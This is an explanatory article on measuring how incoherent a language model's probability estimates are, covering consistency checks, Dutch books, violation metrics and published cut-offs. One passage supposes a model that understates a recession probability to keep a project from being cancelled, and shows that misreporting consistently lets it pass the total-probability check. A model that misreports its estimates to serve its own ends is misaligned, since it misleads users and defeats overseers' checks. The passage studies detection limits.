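# How much incoherence to tolerate in a language model's probability estimates

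## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be incoherent?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about an uncertain event with a probability, such as a 60% chance that a candidate wins or a 26% chance of a recession. People and software then act on the number. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes automated systems that use one probability to decide whether to flag a claim and another to decide whether to send a case to a human. Often nobody knows the right answer at the time, and for a long-range forecast nobody will know it for years.

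A set of stated probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. A stated probability is the number between 0 and 1 that a model gives for an event, or that someone computes from its output. Anyone can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing how the events turn out. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Whoever wins, those probabilities can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. A violation is the measured distance between a set of stated probabilities and what coherence requires. There are several ways to measure that distance, and the examples below use the plain difference.

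There are three common methods, or readouts, for getting a probability from a model. The model can write the number down. A program can inspect the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answer tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate the share for "yes" against "no". Or a tester can ask the model the same question many times and count how often the replies agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) sampled sixteen replies per question in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The three readouts can give different numbers for the same model and question.

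### Four checks on one election

Suppose that Alder and Birch are the only candidates in an election, that one of them must win, and that a recession may or may not follow. A forecaster with a single probability distribution over these events has, in effect, a table like this one:

| | Recession | No recession | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder wins | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Birch wins | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
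| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

Every probability comes from adding cells or, if it is conditional, from dividing one number by another. The probability of a recession is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30 given that Alder wins and 0.08/0.40 = 0.20 given that Birch wins. Stated probabilities about this election are coherent if a single table like this one, with no negative cells and a total of 1, reproduces all of them.

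A tester sees only the model's answers. Researchers usually ask each question in a separate conversation so that the model cannot adjust one answer to match another. They then compare the answers. In each case below, all the model's answers agree with the table except the one under discussion.

The complement check is the test that the probabilities of an event and of its negation sum to 1:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

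If a model gives Alder a 0.60 probability of winning an election and Birch 0.50, the probabilities total 1.10, a violation of 0.10. This check assumes that exactly one of the two candidates will win. With a third candidate in the race, 0.60 and 0.30 would be coherent.

The conjunction check is the test that "A and B" is no more probable than A or than B, and no less probable than their sum minus 1:

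P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

"Alder wins and there is a recession" cannot be more probable than a recession, so its upper limit is 0.26. A model that assigns it 0.31 has committed the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists first documented in people. The lower limit for two events occurring together is above zero only when their probabilities add up to more than 1. An Alder win at 0.60 and no recession at 0.74 add up to 1.34, so the probability of both must be at least 0.34. Assigning 0.25 to "Alder wins and there is no recession" is therefore incoherent.

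The conditional check ties a joint probability to a conditional one:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Here 0.60 × 0.30 is 0.18. If the model gives 0.24 for an Alder win with a recession, the violation is 0.06, even though 0.24 passes the conjunction check. The conditional check requires one more question, but it allows only one value rather than the range that the conjunction check allows.

The total-probability check compares a direct answer with the same answer built up case by case. For an event X and a set of cases z, exactly one of which holds:

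P(X) = the sum, over all cases z, of P(z) × P(X given z)

For the recession, the cases are the two possible winners, and the sum is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.26. If the model answers 0.35 when asked directly "will there be a recession?", the violation is 0.09. The number a user gets therefore depends on how they split up the problem. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this check on seven current models, using cases that the model had to infer from evidence, such as whether a news source is careful, given its track record.

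A failed check does not show which answer is wrong. In the last example, the 0.35 might be a good estimate and the two conditional probabilities too low. Passing a few checks does not establish coherence either. If the race has three candidates and a model gives each a 0.40 chance of winning and a 0.60 chance of losing, every complement check passes, and so does every conjunction check on a pair of candidates, yet the three chances of winning sum to 1.20. Li and colleagues found a smaller excess of this kind in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When exactly one of three labels applied, Jev's probabilities for the three summed to 1.14 on average.

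### De Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book

A method from gambling tests a whole set of answers at once. It treats each stated probability as a price at which the model will both buy and sell. At 0.60, a ticket that pays $100 if Alder wins costs $60. A trader can sell tickets on both candidates to the model that states 0.60 for Alder and 0.50 for Birch, collecting $110. Whichever candidate wins, the trader pays out $100 and the model loses $10. If the two probabilities had summed to 0.90, the trader would have bought both tickets from the model instead. A set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

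A model's probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability, and incoherent otherwise. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out this result for a finite collection of events. Suppose the model gives an event probability p. A trader who puts a stake b on the event gains b(1 − p) if it happens and loses bp if it does not; a negative b is a bet against the event. A Dutch book is a set of stakes, one for each event, that gives the trader a total profit in every possible outcome.

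If such a distribution exists, each bet has an expected profit of zero under it, and so does any combination of bets. No combination can therefore make a profit in every outcome. The converse makes the theorem useful for testing, because it guarantees that every incoherent set of answers has a Dutch book. A standard optimization program can find the most profitable one.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's actual answers about a stock's next-day return. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to a return in the combined range. The last probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. Suppose a ticket for each range pays $100 if the return falls within it, and the model's probabilities set the prices. A trader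 who buys the two narrow tickets for $78.33 and sells the wide one for $81.67 makes $3.34 whatever the stock does.

Language models mostly do not bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that incoherent people need not suffer the "sure loss" either. The loss happens only if someone places and settles the bets, an incoherent person can decline to bet, and a bookmaker could just as well take the losing side. Philosophers still argue over whether exposure to such a loss makes incoherence irrational. Testing a model does not require an answer to that question, since Andrews and Sarkar use the guaranteed profit only to measure how far the model's answers are from coherence.

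### Coherence is neither accuracy nor calibration

A forecaster who is certain that Birch will win and that a recession will follow puts 1.00 in one cell of the table and zeros in the other three. This is a legitimate probability distribution, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it, but it is as wrong as possible if Alder wins and the economy grows. Andrews and Sarkar give the similar example of a dogmatist who is sure that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%.

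Calibration is a different property from coherence. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, counts a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which the forecaster assigns a 30% probability happen. Evaluations of language models rely heavily on calibration, but Matta and colleagues show that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in deciding which answers to trust. In their example, a model gets 70% of its answers right and attaches a confidence of 0.70 to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for a certain answer as for a guess.

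A constant like that is usually incoherent as well, since 0.70 for Alder and 0.70 for Birch sum to 1.40. However, Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the complement check and the two-case total-probability check. Such a forecaster also passes the conjunction check but fails the conditional check, because 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.25, not 0.50.

Calibration is how well a model's probabilities match outcomes, averaged over many cases, whereas coherence is whether its answers about a single case are consistent with each other. A model can therefore have a good calibration score on positively worded questions and still contradict itself when a question is worded negatively. In Li and colleagues' example, a model gives a probability of 0.7 that some evidence supports a claim and 0.6 that it doesn't. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian (a forecaster who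 updates one probability distribution as evidence comes in) expects to be well calibrated, but this is only the forecaster's own expectation, and the dogmatist also expects to be well calibrated.

### Why some incoherence has to pass

Under de Finetti's theorem, probabilities are either coherent or incoherent, with no degrees in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a Dutch book with someone who assigns 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation, and so pays $1.02 for bets that are certain to return $1. Logically, that person is in the same category as someone who assigns 0.90 to both.

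A test that flagged every departure from coherence would flag nearly every forecaster. Rounding alone can cause a departure. A flawless forecaster with three equally likely outcomes, reporting two decimals, gives each a probability of 0.33, for a total of 0.99. Another cause is repeat noise, the variation in the answer when someone asks the identical question again. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which they consider no reason to discard the model.

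In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of factual statements. At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and subject area, but the typical pair needed a correction of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per number, depending on the subject. These figures do not carry over directly to stated probabilities, because the probabilities came from classifiers trained on the models' internal activity and the study allowed a third truth value besides true and false. Stated probabilities show a similar pattern, though. The two most coherent models in Potash's study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed the total-probability requirement by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Half of their violations were no larger than about half a point, but a zero-tolerance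 test would still have flagged them.

A test for incoherence needs a tolerance, which is the largest violation it will ignore. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms (warnings where nothing is wrong) but increases misses (faults that raise no warning). An invented example shows how steep this tradeoff can be. Suppose a coherent model's answers vary independently around their proper values, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sum in a complement check, which should be 1, then has a standard deviation of about 0.028. Suppose a second model has the same variation, plus a real fault that raises its sums to 1.05 on average.

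| Tolerance | False alarms on the coherent model | Misses on the faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 29% of checks | 24% of checks |
| 0.06 | 3% of checks | 64% of checks |

No tolerance does well on both counts here, because the fault is not much bigger than the noise. To improve both at once, the tester has to reduce the noise, for instance by averaging repeated answers, or judge the model on many checks together.

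### Three things a warning could mean

The right tolerance also depends on what the incoherence indicates. The most harmless possibility is that the model's estimates are unstable. Its answers can vary when the same question is repeated (repeat noise) or reworded without changing its meaning (wording noise). Two unstable answers will often be inconsistent with each other even if the model's typical answers are perfectly coherent.

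A model's probabilities can also be incoherent because the judgments themselves do not fit together. This persistent incoherence is the part of a violation that remains after a tester averages out or subtracts the noise from repeated askings and changes in wording. Potash separated the two by asking a subset of questions in three wordings. It measured violations in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had about the same wording noise and the same average violation, 0.26, or roughly 6.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. But the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM, with a 95% interval reaching down to zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging over several askings should therefore remove much of GLM's violation but leave most of Gemini's, and a single tolerance on the raw violation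 would have treated both models alike. The intervals overlap, so this contrast between the two models is tentative, but the distinction between noise and persistent incoherence does not depend on it.

If a model's estimate of a single probability varies across repeated answers, the tolerance should depend on how much variation the user's decision can withstand. If its probabilities are inconsistent with each other, the tolerance should apply to the inconsistency that remains after averaging repeated answers. It can be much tighter in this case because averaging removes most of the noise.

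The most worrying interpretation of incoherence is strategic misreporting, in which the model states a probability that differs from its own estimate because the false number serves some end. Suppose a model's own estimate of a recession is 0.26, but it states 0.10 to keep a project from being cancelled. If it answers the other questions honestly, the total-probability check shows a gap of 0.16. If it also lowers the two conditional probabilities, to 0.12 under Alder and 0.07 under Birch, the total-probability sum is 0.10 and the gap disappears, so a model that misreports consistently can pass the check.

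A large violation of coherence is also poor evidence that a model is misreporting its beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs. Matta and colleagues similarly note that a violation shows either that the model's underlying beliefs are incoherent or that the readout does not reflect them faithfully, but not which. Neither fault involves any intent to mislead. Better evidence of misreporting would be a violation that is larger when the model has something to gain from a particular answer than on similar questions where it has nothing at stake. A tolerance meant to detect misreporting would have to apply to that difference, and a model with large but steady violations could pass it.

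## How should the size of a violation be measured?

A tolerance of 0.05 is meaningful only if the tester specifies what it measures. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums miss 1 by 0.10, so a test that measures only the distance from 1 treats the two violations as equal. Paleka and colleagues consider this wrong for many applications.

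Subtracting the negation's probability from 1 gives a second estimate of the event's probability. For the middle pair, 0.50 and 0.60, the two estimates are 0.50 and 0.40. For the extreme pair, 0.89 and 0.01, they are 0.89 and 0.99. The estimates differ by ten percentage points in both cases, but the implied chance that the event doesn't happen is 50% or 60% for the middle pair and 11% or 1% for the extreme pair.

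The five measures below apply to the complement check. The stated probability of the event is p, the stated probability of its negation is q, and d is the absolute value of p + q − 1. All logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | Middle pair (0.50, 0.60) | Extreme pair (0.89, 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute deviation | d | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance | d/√2 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
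| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | d/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Arbitrage metric | −2 ln(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)) | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Log-odds gap | size of ln(p/(1−p)) + ln(q/(1−q)) | 0.41 | 2.50 |

The top three measures rate the pairs as equal. The other two rate the extreme pair about six times worse.

### Measures in percentage points

The absolute deviation is the gap between the two sides of a check's equation or, for the conjunction check, how far an answer goes past a limit. Li and colleagues use it as their main measure. It suits a user whose losses grow in proportion to the error in the probability, regardless of how high or low the probability is.

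The straight-line distance has a geometric meaning. Plot the two answers as a point in a square. The coherent pairs form the diagonal line where p + q = 1, and the violation is the distance from the point to that line. With more events the square becomes a higher-dimensional box, and the coherent answers fill a flat-sided region inside it. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers r:

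L2 distance = min over coherent r of √(Σᵢ (pᵢ − rᵢ)²)

The nearest coherent answers are 0.45 and 0.55 for the middle pair, and 0.94 and 0.06 for the extreme pair. Each answer moves by 0.05, so the distance for both pairs is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071. This measure suits a tester who plans to replace the model's answers with the nearest coherent ones, because it gives the size of that correction.

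Andrews and Sarkar instead compute the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The trader chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, negative for a bet against it:

guaranteed profit = max over stakes with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1 of (min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ))

Total stakes must be limited because a trader could otherwise double the profit by doubling every bet. Finding the most profitable bets under this limit is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The best bets here are those from the election example, where the trader sells both tickets to the middle pair, whose sum is above 1, and buys both from the extreme pair, whose sum is below 1. With half a ticket on each event, the profit is 0.05 either way.

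The profit of 0.05 is also the amount by which each answer had to move to become coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals the largest change to any single answer, when the coherent answers are chosen to make that largest change as small as possible.

The proof treats the bet as a game against an opponent who picks a probability distribution over the outcomes. Letting the opponent pick a distribution instead of a single outcome does not hurt the trader, since an average profit is never below the lowest one. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose first. Once the distribution is fixed, the trader does best by staking everything on the event whose stated probability differs most from its probability under that distribution, and the average profit is that difference. The opponent therefore picks the distribution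 that makes the largest difference as small as possible.

A guaranteed profit of 0.05 means that the stated answers can be made coherent by changing each one by at most five percentage points, and that no smaller limit would be enough. This measure suits a tester who wants to limit how much any single answer must be corrected.

For the complement check, these three measures are multiples of one another, so a tolerance on one can be converted to a tolerance on another. The conversion factors change when there are more events. Suppose the probabilities of n mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, sum to 1 + d. As long as the correction pushes no answer below 0, the L2 distance is d/√n and the guaranteed profit is d/n. In one of Kotawala's cases, four language models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026, without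 seeing the other sectors. Their probabilities summed to 2.50, so the absolute deviation is 1.50, the L2 distance about 0.75 and the guaranteed profit about 0.375.

The conversion from absolute deviation to guaranteed profit varies even within the conjunction check, because the upper limit compares two answers and the lower limit compares three. Violating either limit by 0.06 gives an absolute deviation of 0.06, but the guaranteed profit is typically 0.03 at the upper limit and 0.02 at the lower limit.

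### Measures that stretch the ends of the scale

The log-odds gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two estimates' odds. In the middle pair, 0.5 and 0.4, the odds are 1 to 1 and 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5. In the extreme pair, 0.89 and 0.99, the odds are about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1, a ratio of about 12.

Log-odds are the right scale when someone will update the probability on new evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of both estimates by the same factor, which leaves the log-odds gap unchanged but can greatly alter the gap in percentage points. Suppose new evidence is twenty times as likely if the event will not happen. Estimates of 0.50 and 0.40 fall to about 0.05 and 0.03, and the disagreement hardly matters any more, while estimates of 0.89 and 0.99, which are also ten points apart, fall to about 0.29 and 0.83.

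Li and colleagues report the log-odds gap as a secondary check, for a different reason. Confident answers leave little room for a deviation in percentage points. If a model gives an event 0.02 and its negation anything from 0.95 to 1, the absolute deviation cannot exceed 0.03. A model that is more confident, or that has memorized the answers, can therefore look more coherent than it is. They also use a remedy that works with any measure, which is to compare two systems only on questions where both gave the event probabilities within 0.10 of each other.

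The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues also counts a given gap between probabilities as larger near 0 and 1, but less drastically. It is the largest profit a trader can guarantee across all the questions in a check when trading with an automated market maker that changes its price with every trade. Moving the price of an event from p to r earns the trader ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1−r)/(1−p)) if it does not. Because the price moves, the guaranteed profit is usually finite even without a limit on stakes.

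For the complement check, the trader moves the event's price to r and the negation's price to 1 − r. The total profit is

- 2 ln r − ln p − ln(1−q) if the event happens
- 2 ln(1−r) − ln(1−p) − ln q if it does not.

The guaranteed profit is highest where these are equal, which happens when the odds of r are the geometric mean of the odds in the two estimates. Substituting that r into either line gives the formula in the table. For the extreme pair, r is about 0.966, compared with 0.94 for the L2 correction, so the arbitrage metric gives more weight to the more extreme estimate.

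Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, reach the same formula through information theory. Their loss for each event is the binary KL divergence, p\* ln(p\*/p) + (1−p\*) ln((1−p\*)/(1−p)). It is the extra surprise a forecaster should expect from using p when the true probability is p\*. They add this up over the events and take the coherent probabilities p\* that make the total smallest. For an event and its negation, their exact result simplifies to the arbitrage metric. They also derive an approximation for small violations, which in terms of m, the midpoint of the two estimates, is

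arbitrage metric ≈ d² / (4m(1−m))

The metric grows with d², the square of the miss. The answers 0.50 and 0.51 miss by a tenth as much as 0.50 and 0.60, but score a hundredth as much, about 0.0001. An arbitrage score of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a miss of about 0.10 when the estimates are near 0.50 and about 0.04 when they are near 0.95, rather than to a miss of one percentage point.

Hess and Levine also consider the divergence with p and p\* swapped. For an event and its negation, the swapped version never exceeds 1.39, while the original is infinite if the model is certain of both. They recommend the original for correcting one forecaster's probabilities when these will be scored with a logarithmic rule, and the swapped version for pooling independent sources.

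The arbitrage metric's main advantage is that it measures different kinds of check in the same unit, so a tester can compare or add the scores. For the conditional check, it treats the product P(A) × P(B given A) and the direct answer P(A and B) as two estimates of one event and scores the gap between them. In the election example, where the product was 0.18 and the direct answer 0.24, the score is about 0.005. Most other checks have no convenient formula, and Paleka and colleagues compute those scores numerically.

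The paper also uses a "frequentist" metric, which divides the miss, d, by the spread expected from a forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. For the complement check, the metric is d/√(p(1−p) + q(1−q) + 0.001), which gives 0.14 for the middle pair and 0.30 for the extreme one.

### What clipping does

The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so a single stated probability of 0 or 1 can make the log-odds gap infinite. Li and colleagues avoid this by clipping probabilities to the range 0.01 to 0.99, so no gap can exceed 9.19.

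With clipping, the score of an extreme answer depends partly on the limit the tester chooses. If a model gives an event 0.90 and its negation 0, the log-odds gap is 2.40 with a limit of 0.01 and 4.71 with a limit of 0.001. Clipping also hides disagreements about rare events, so it would be a poor way to test a model that forecasts rare disasters. For example, a model that answers 0.999 for an event and 0.01 for its negation puts the chance that the event fails to happen at either 0.1% or 1%. The unclipped gap is 2.31, but clipping at 0.01 and 0.99 reduces it to zero.

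Moving the limit closer to 0 also has a drawback, because small rounding differences produce large gaps in log-odds there. Jev, the commercial model that Li and colleagues tested, reports probabilities to two decimals. Moving from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the log-odds by 0.70, as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.67. A limit much below 0.01 therefore makes sense only if the model reports more decimals.

The arbitrage metric rarely needs clipping, because on the complement check the score is infinite only if the model gives both the event and its negation a probability of 1, or gives both a probability of 0. Answers of 0.90 and 0, for example, score 0.105.

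### Why one cut-off cannot serve sets of different sizes

Recall the three-candidate race in which a model gives each candidate a 0.40 chance of winning and a 0.60 chance of losing. The violation depends on how many of these six answers the tester collects:

| Answers collected | Guaranteed profit | L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning and losing, for two candidates | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the third candidate winning | 0.067 | 0.141 |
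| All six | 0.067 | 0.163 |

Adding a question never lowers the guaranteed profit, the arbitrage metric or the L2 distance, as long as the earlier answers stay the same. The guaranteed profit cannot fall because a trader can ignore the new event and keep the old bets. For the arbitrage metric, the trader can likewise leave the new price unchanged. For the L2 distance, any coherent answers to the longer list are also coherent on the shorter one, and an extra coordinate cannot reduce the distance.

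Noise makes this a practical problem. Suppose again that the coherent model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that they stay well away from 0 and 1. The typical (root-mean-square) L2 distance for a complement pair is then 0.02. Andrews and Sarkar ask about 14 events built from four ranges of a stock's return. Three numbers determine all 14 probabilities, which leaves 11 independent ways for errors to break coherence, so the typical distance rises to 0.02 × √11, or 0.066. A cut-off of 0.05 would flag the complement pair about once in 80 tests and the 14-event set more than four times in five, even though the model is equally coherent in both. To account for this, Kotawala subtracts a noise allowance, proportional to the number of questions, from the squared distance.

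The guaranteed profit is less sensitive to some kinds of error, such as rounding. Rounding to four decimals moves each answer by at most 0.00005, so it adds at most 0.00005 to the profit however many events there are. Other incoherence still raises the profit as questions are added. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about the joint returns of two stocks to the 28 questions about each stock separately, the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, rose by 0.0024. The average profit against the same model on the basic 14-event set was only 0.0021.

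The size of a violation depends on the logical relations among the questions as well as their number. Another experiment used sets of eight events and varied how tightly logic tied the events together. The tightly linked sets had an average profit 0.0010 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days. A cut-off is therefore specific to a list of questions and the logical relations among them. Dividing the violation by the number of events does not solve the problem, because a tester could lower the average by adding easy questions that the model answers coherently.

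A tester who runs the same check many times also has to choose between averaging the violations and counting how many exceed a cut-off. The two methods can rank models in opposite orders. Li and colleagues found that Jev missed the complement requirement by more than 0.10 on 19.0% of pairs, compared with 11.9% for the written probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. But Jev's average miss was smaller, at 0.064 compared with 0.122, because Qwen's large misses were much larger.

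## Which cut-offs have been used, and where did they come from?

Published cut-offs for incoherence differ by a factor of more than a hundred. On a complement check with both answers near 0.50, the strictest allows a miss of 0.002 and the loosest about 0.31. Researchers gave reasons for only a few of these cut-offs. They used most of them to describe results, such as the share of answers that miss by more than 0.10, and did not propose them as alarm levels. A tester who borrows one as a tolerance should know what it was originally used to measure.

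### "Strong" violations in 2023

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 forecasting questions. They scored every violation from 0 to 1 and called it "strong" if the score exceeded 0.2. They gave no reason for choosing 0.2, and its meaning varies between their four checks:

| Check | How they scored it | What a score of 0.2 means | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
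| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complement | Distance of the sum from 1 | A sum of 0.80 or 1.20 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | Highest minus lowest answer across four wordings | A spread of 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecasts and years | ρ = 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A) | A gap of 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

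The check on order over time uses quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, which cannot get slower. The models forecast each quantity for five different years. The score depends only on the order of the forecasts, so swapping the forecasts for two neighbouring years scores 0.05 whether they differ by a hundredth of a second or a whole second. Even swapping those for the first and third years scores exactly 0.2, which does not count as strong.

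For Bayes' rule, the square root makes the cut-off much tighter. A gap of 0.05 between the two products counts as a strong violation, even though a sum of 1.05 is not one on the complement check. Fluri and colleagues took GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule as a sign that more complex checks could keep revealing faults as models improve, but the square root may account for part of that result. A tighter limit may still be justified here, because products of probabilities are smaller than the probabilities themselves.

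Two figures in the paper help to judge whether the 0.2 cut-off is high enough. The models often answered in multiples of 5%, and by the paper's estimate this rounding could add up to 0.05 to some violations, well short of 0.2. When GPT-3.5-turbo was asked the identical question four times, about 6% of tests still exceeded the cut-off, compared with about 30% when the question was reworded. Random variation between repeated answers could therefore produce a "strong" violation by itself, though it explained only a minority of them.

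A cut-off this high can also make a model look better than it is. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong violations of the complement check fell to 2.9%. They said the model came close to acing the test with this "lenience threshold", but the probabilities it gave to a question and its opposite still added up to 0.06 more or less than 1 on average.

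In another experiment, on the chess program Leela Chess Zero, they reported results at several cut-offs so that readers could apply their own tolerance. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling should not change the rating. The largest change in rating exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of positions, 0.1 for 6.1% and 0.25 for 0.6%.

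### Two parties at 110%

Paleka and colleagues fail a set of answers if it scores 0.01 or more on their arbitrage metric. They chose this level to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 of winning the same presidential election, which add up to 1.10. They call the cut-off a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose, and say they had to pick one.

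A worked example like this lets readers judge the tolerance without understanding the metric, because they only have to decide whether 110% is too much. But the paper doesn't explain why it uses 110% rather than, say, 105%. The metric grows with the square of the miss, so a 105% example, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, would have given a cut-off of about 0.0025, a quarter of the one used.

The paper also applies the 0.01 cut-off from the election example to the nine other kinds of check. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of complement checks, 41% of conditional checks and 24% of conjunction checks on questions from forecasting websites. The cut-off for the frequentist metric is based on the same 110% case, but for other answers, what counts as a failure depends on the metric. The two metrics gave similar failure rates on the complement check, 58% and 61%. On the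 total-probability check, the same answers failed 47% of the time by the arbitrage metric and 69% by the frequentist one.

### Round numbers in later work

Several later papers use 0.05 and 0.10. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models about uncertain claims and their negations. They allow "room for noise below a reasonable threshold" but do not name the threshold. They report how often the two probabilities' sum differed from 1 by more than 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. GPT-4o, when asked directly for a probability, exceeded these margins in 82%, 59% and 46% of checks, so the cut-off determines whether it fails most checks or fewer than half.

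The choice of cut-off can also change which model looks better. In one experiment, the models wrote arguments for and against each claim before a program computed the final probability. GPT-4o missed by more than 5 points 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the smaller GPT-4o mini, but it missed by more than 15 points 51% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o results cover only 100 claims, so these differences could be due to chance.

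Li and colleagues count a complement pair as failing if it misses by more than 0.10. When they read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from its first answer token, 66.5% of pairs failed. They don't explain why they chose 0.10, but their conclusions don't depend on it. To show that Jev is incoherent, they compare its average miss, 0.064, with a noise floor of 0.013. The average miss is about five times the noise floor, which rules out repeat noise as the main cause. They don't propose a ratio at which a warning should begin.

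They also report a rule based on how people use the answers. A pair fails if the probabilities for a claim and its negation are both above 0.5 or both below it, because a system that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would then accept both or reject both. Jev's answers failed in 32 of 480 pairs, and Qwen's failed in 57 when it wrote its probabilities out. The rule ignores how far the two probabilities are from summing to 1, so 0.51 and 0.51 fail while 0.95 and 0.45 pass.

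Kotawala also reports results at 0.05 and 0.10, but these are L2 distances from the nearest coherent answers. A distance of 0.05 corresponds to probabilities that add up to about 1.07 for two exclusive outcomes and 1.14 for eight. In one test, four leading models each supplied some of the probabilities for a set of exclusive outcomes. Of the combined sets, 97.8% were incoherent, 43.3% had a distance above 0.05, and 25.7% had one above 0.10. The paper doesn't argue for either level in advance, but one of its results gives some support to 0.05. Prompts intended to make the answers more coherent made them less coherent in ten cases, and in nine of these the original distance was below 0.05. Trying to repair small violations with prompts may therefore do more harm than good.

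Kotawala fits two higher cut-offs for deciding when to act, using the results of 1,770 simulated bets. A distance of about 0.15 caught 91% of the bets on which incoherence caused the largest losses, while flagging a quarter of all bets. A distance of about 0.22 flagged fewer bets but caught only half of those with the largest losses. Kotawala recommends 0.15 where correcting the answers takes little effort and 0.22 where a warning leads to something that takes more effort, such as a human review. These are the only cut-offs in this group of papers that come from measured losses.

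Andrews and Sarkar use much finer levels. They tested GPT-OSS-120B on 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date. A trader could guarantee a profit against the model of at least 0.1% of the total stake on 48 stock-days, at least 0.5% on 15 and at least 1% on 6. They don't explain why they chose these levels, though even the lowest is twenty times the profit that rounding could produce. The levels suit this model, which was the most coherent of the fifteen they tested. The average guaranteed profit against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, was 19.9%, so all three levels would be too low to be of much use for that model.

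Potash calls an answer coherent if its log-odds gap on the total-probability check is at most 0.1, incoherent if the gap is above 0.5, and neither if it falls in between. Near a probability of 0.50, gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 are about 2.5 and 12 percentage points, but near 0.95 they are only about 0.5 and 2.4 points. Potash gives no reason for these cut-offs and uses the labels to compare errors between the two groups of answers. Out of 130 tests per model, GPT-6.1 Sol had 2 gaps above 0.5, Grok 4.7 had 20 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 32.

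The same paper has a separate rule for whole models, based on noise. It reports persistent incoherence if the 95% confidence interval for the persistent part of the violation excludes zero. GPT-6.1 Sol meets this criterion with an estimate of only 0.08, but Grok doesn't with an estimate of 0.21, because its answers varied more with wording and its wider interval included zero. Such a rule tests whether there is enough evidence of some persistent incoherence, whether or not it is large enough to matter, and can miss persistent incoherence in a noisier model.

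### Zero tolerance for nested claims

Some tests allow no violations. This cut-off of zero is the only one that comes directly from the rules of probability. A genus can't contain more species than the family it belongs to, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by ten points than to win. If a model's answers put such a pair in the wrong order, they contradict each other by any standard.

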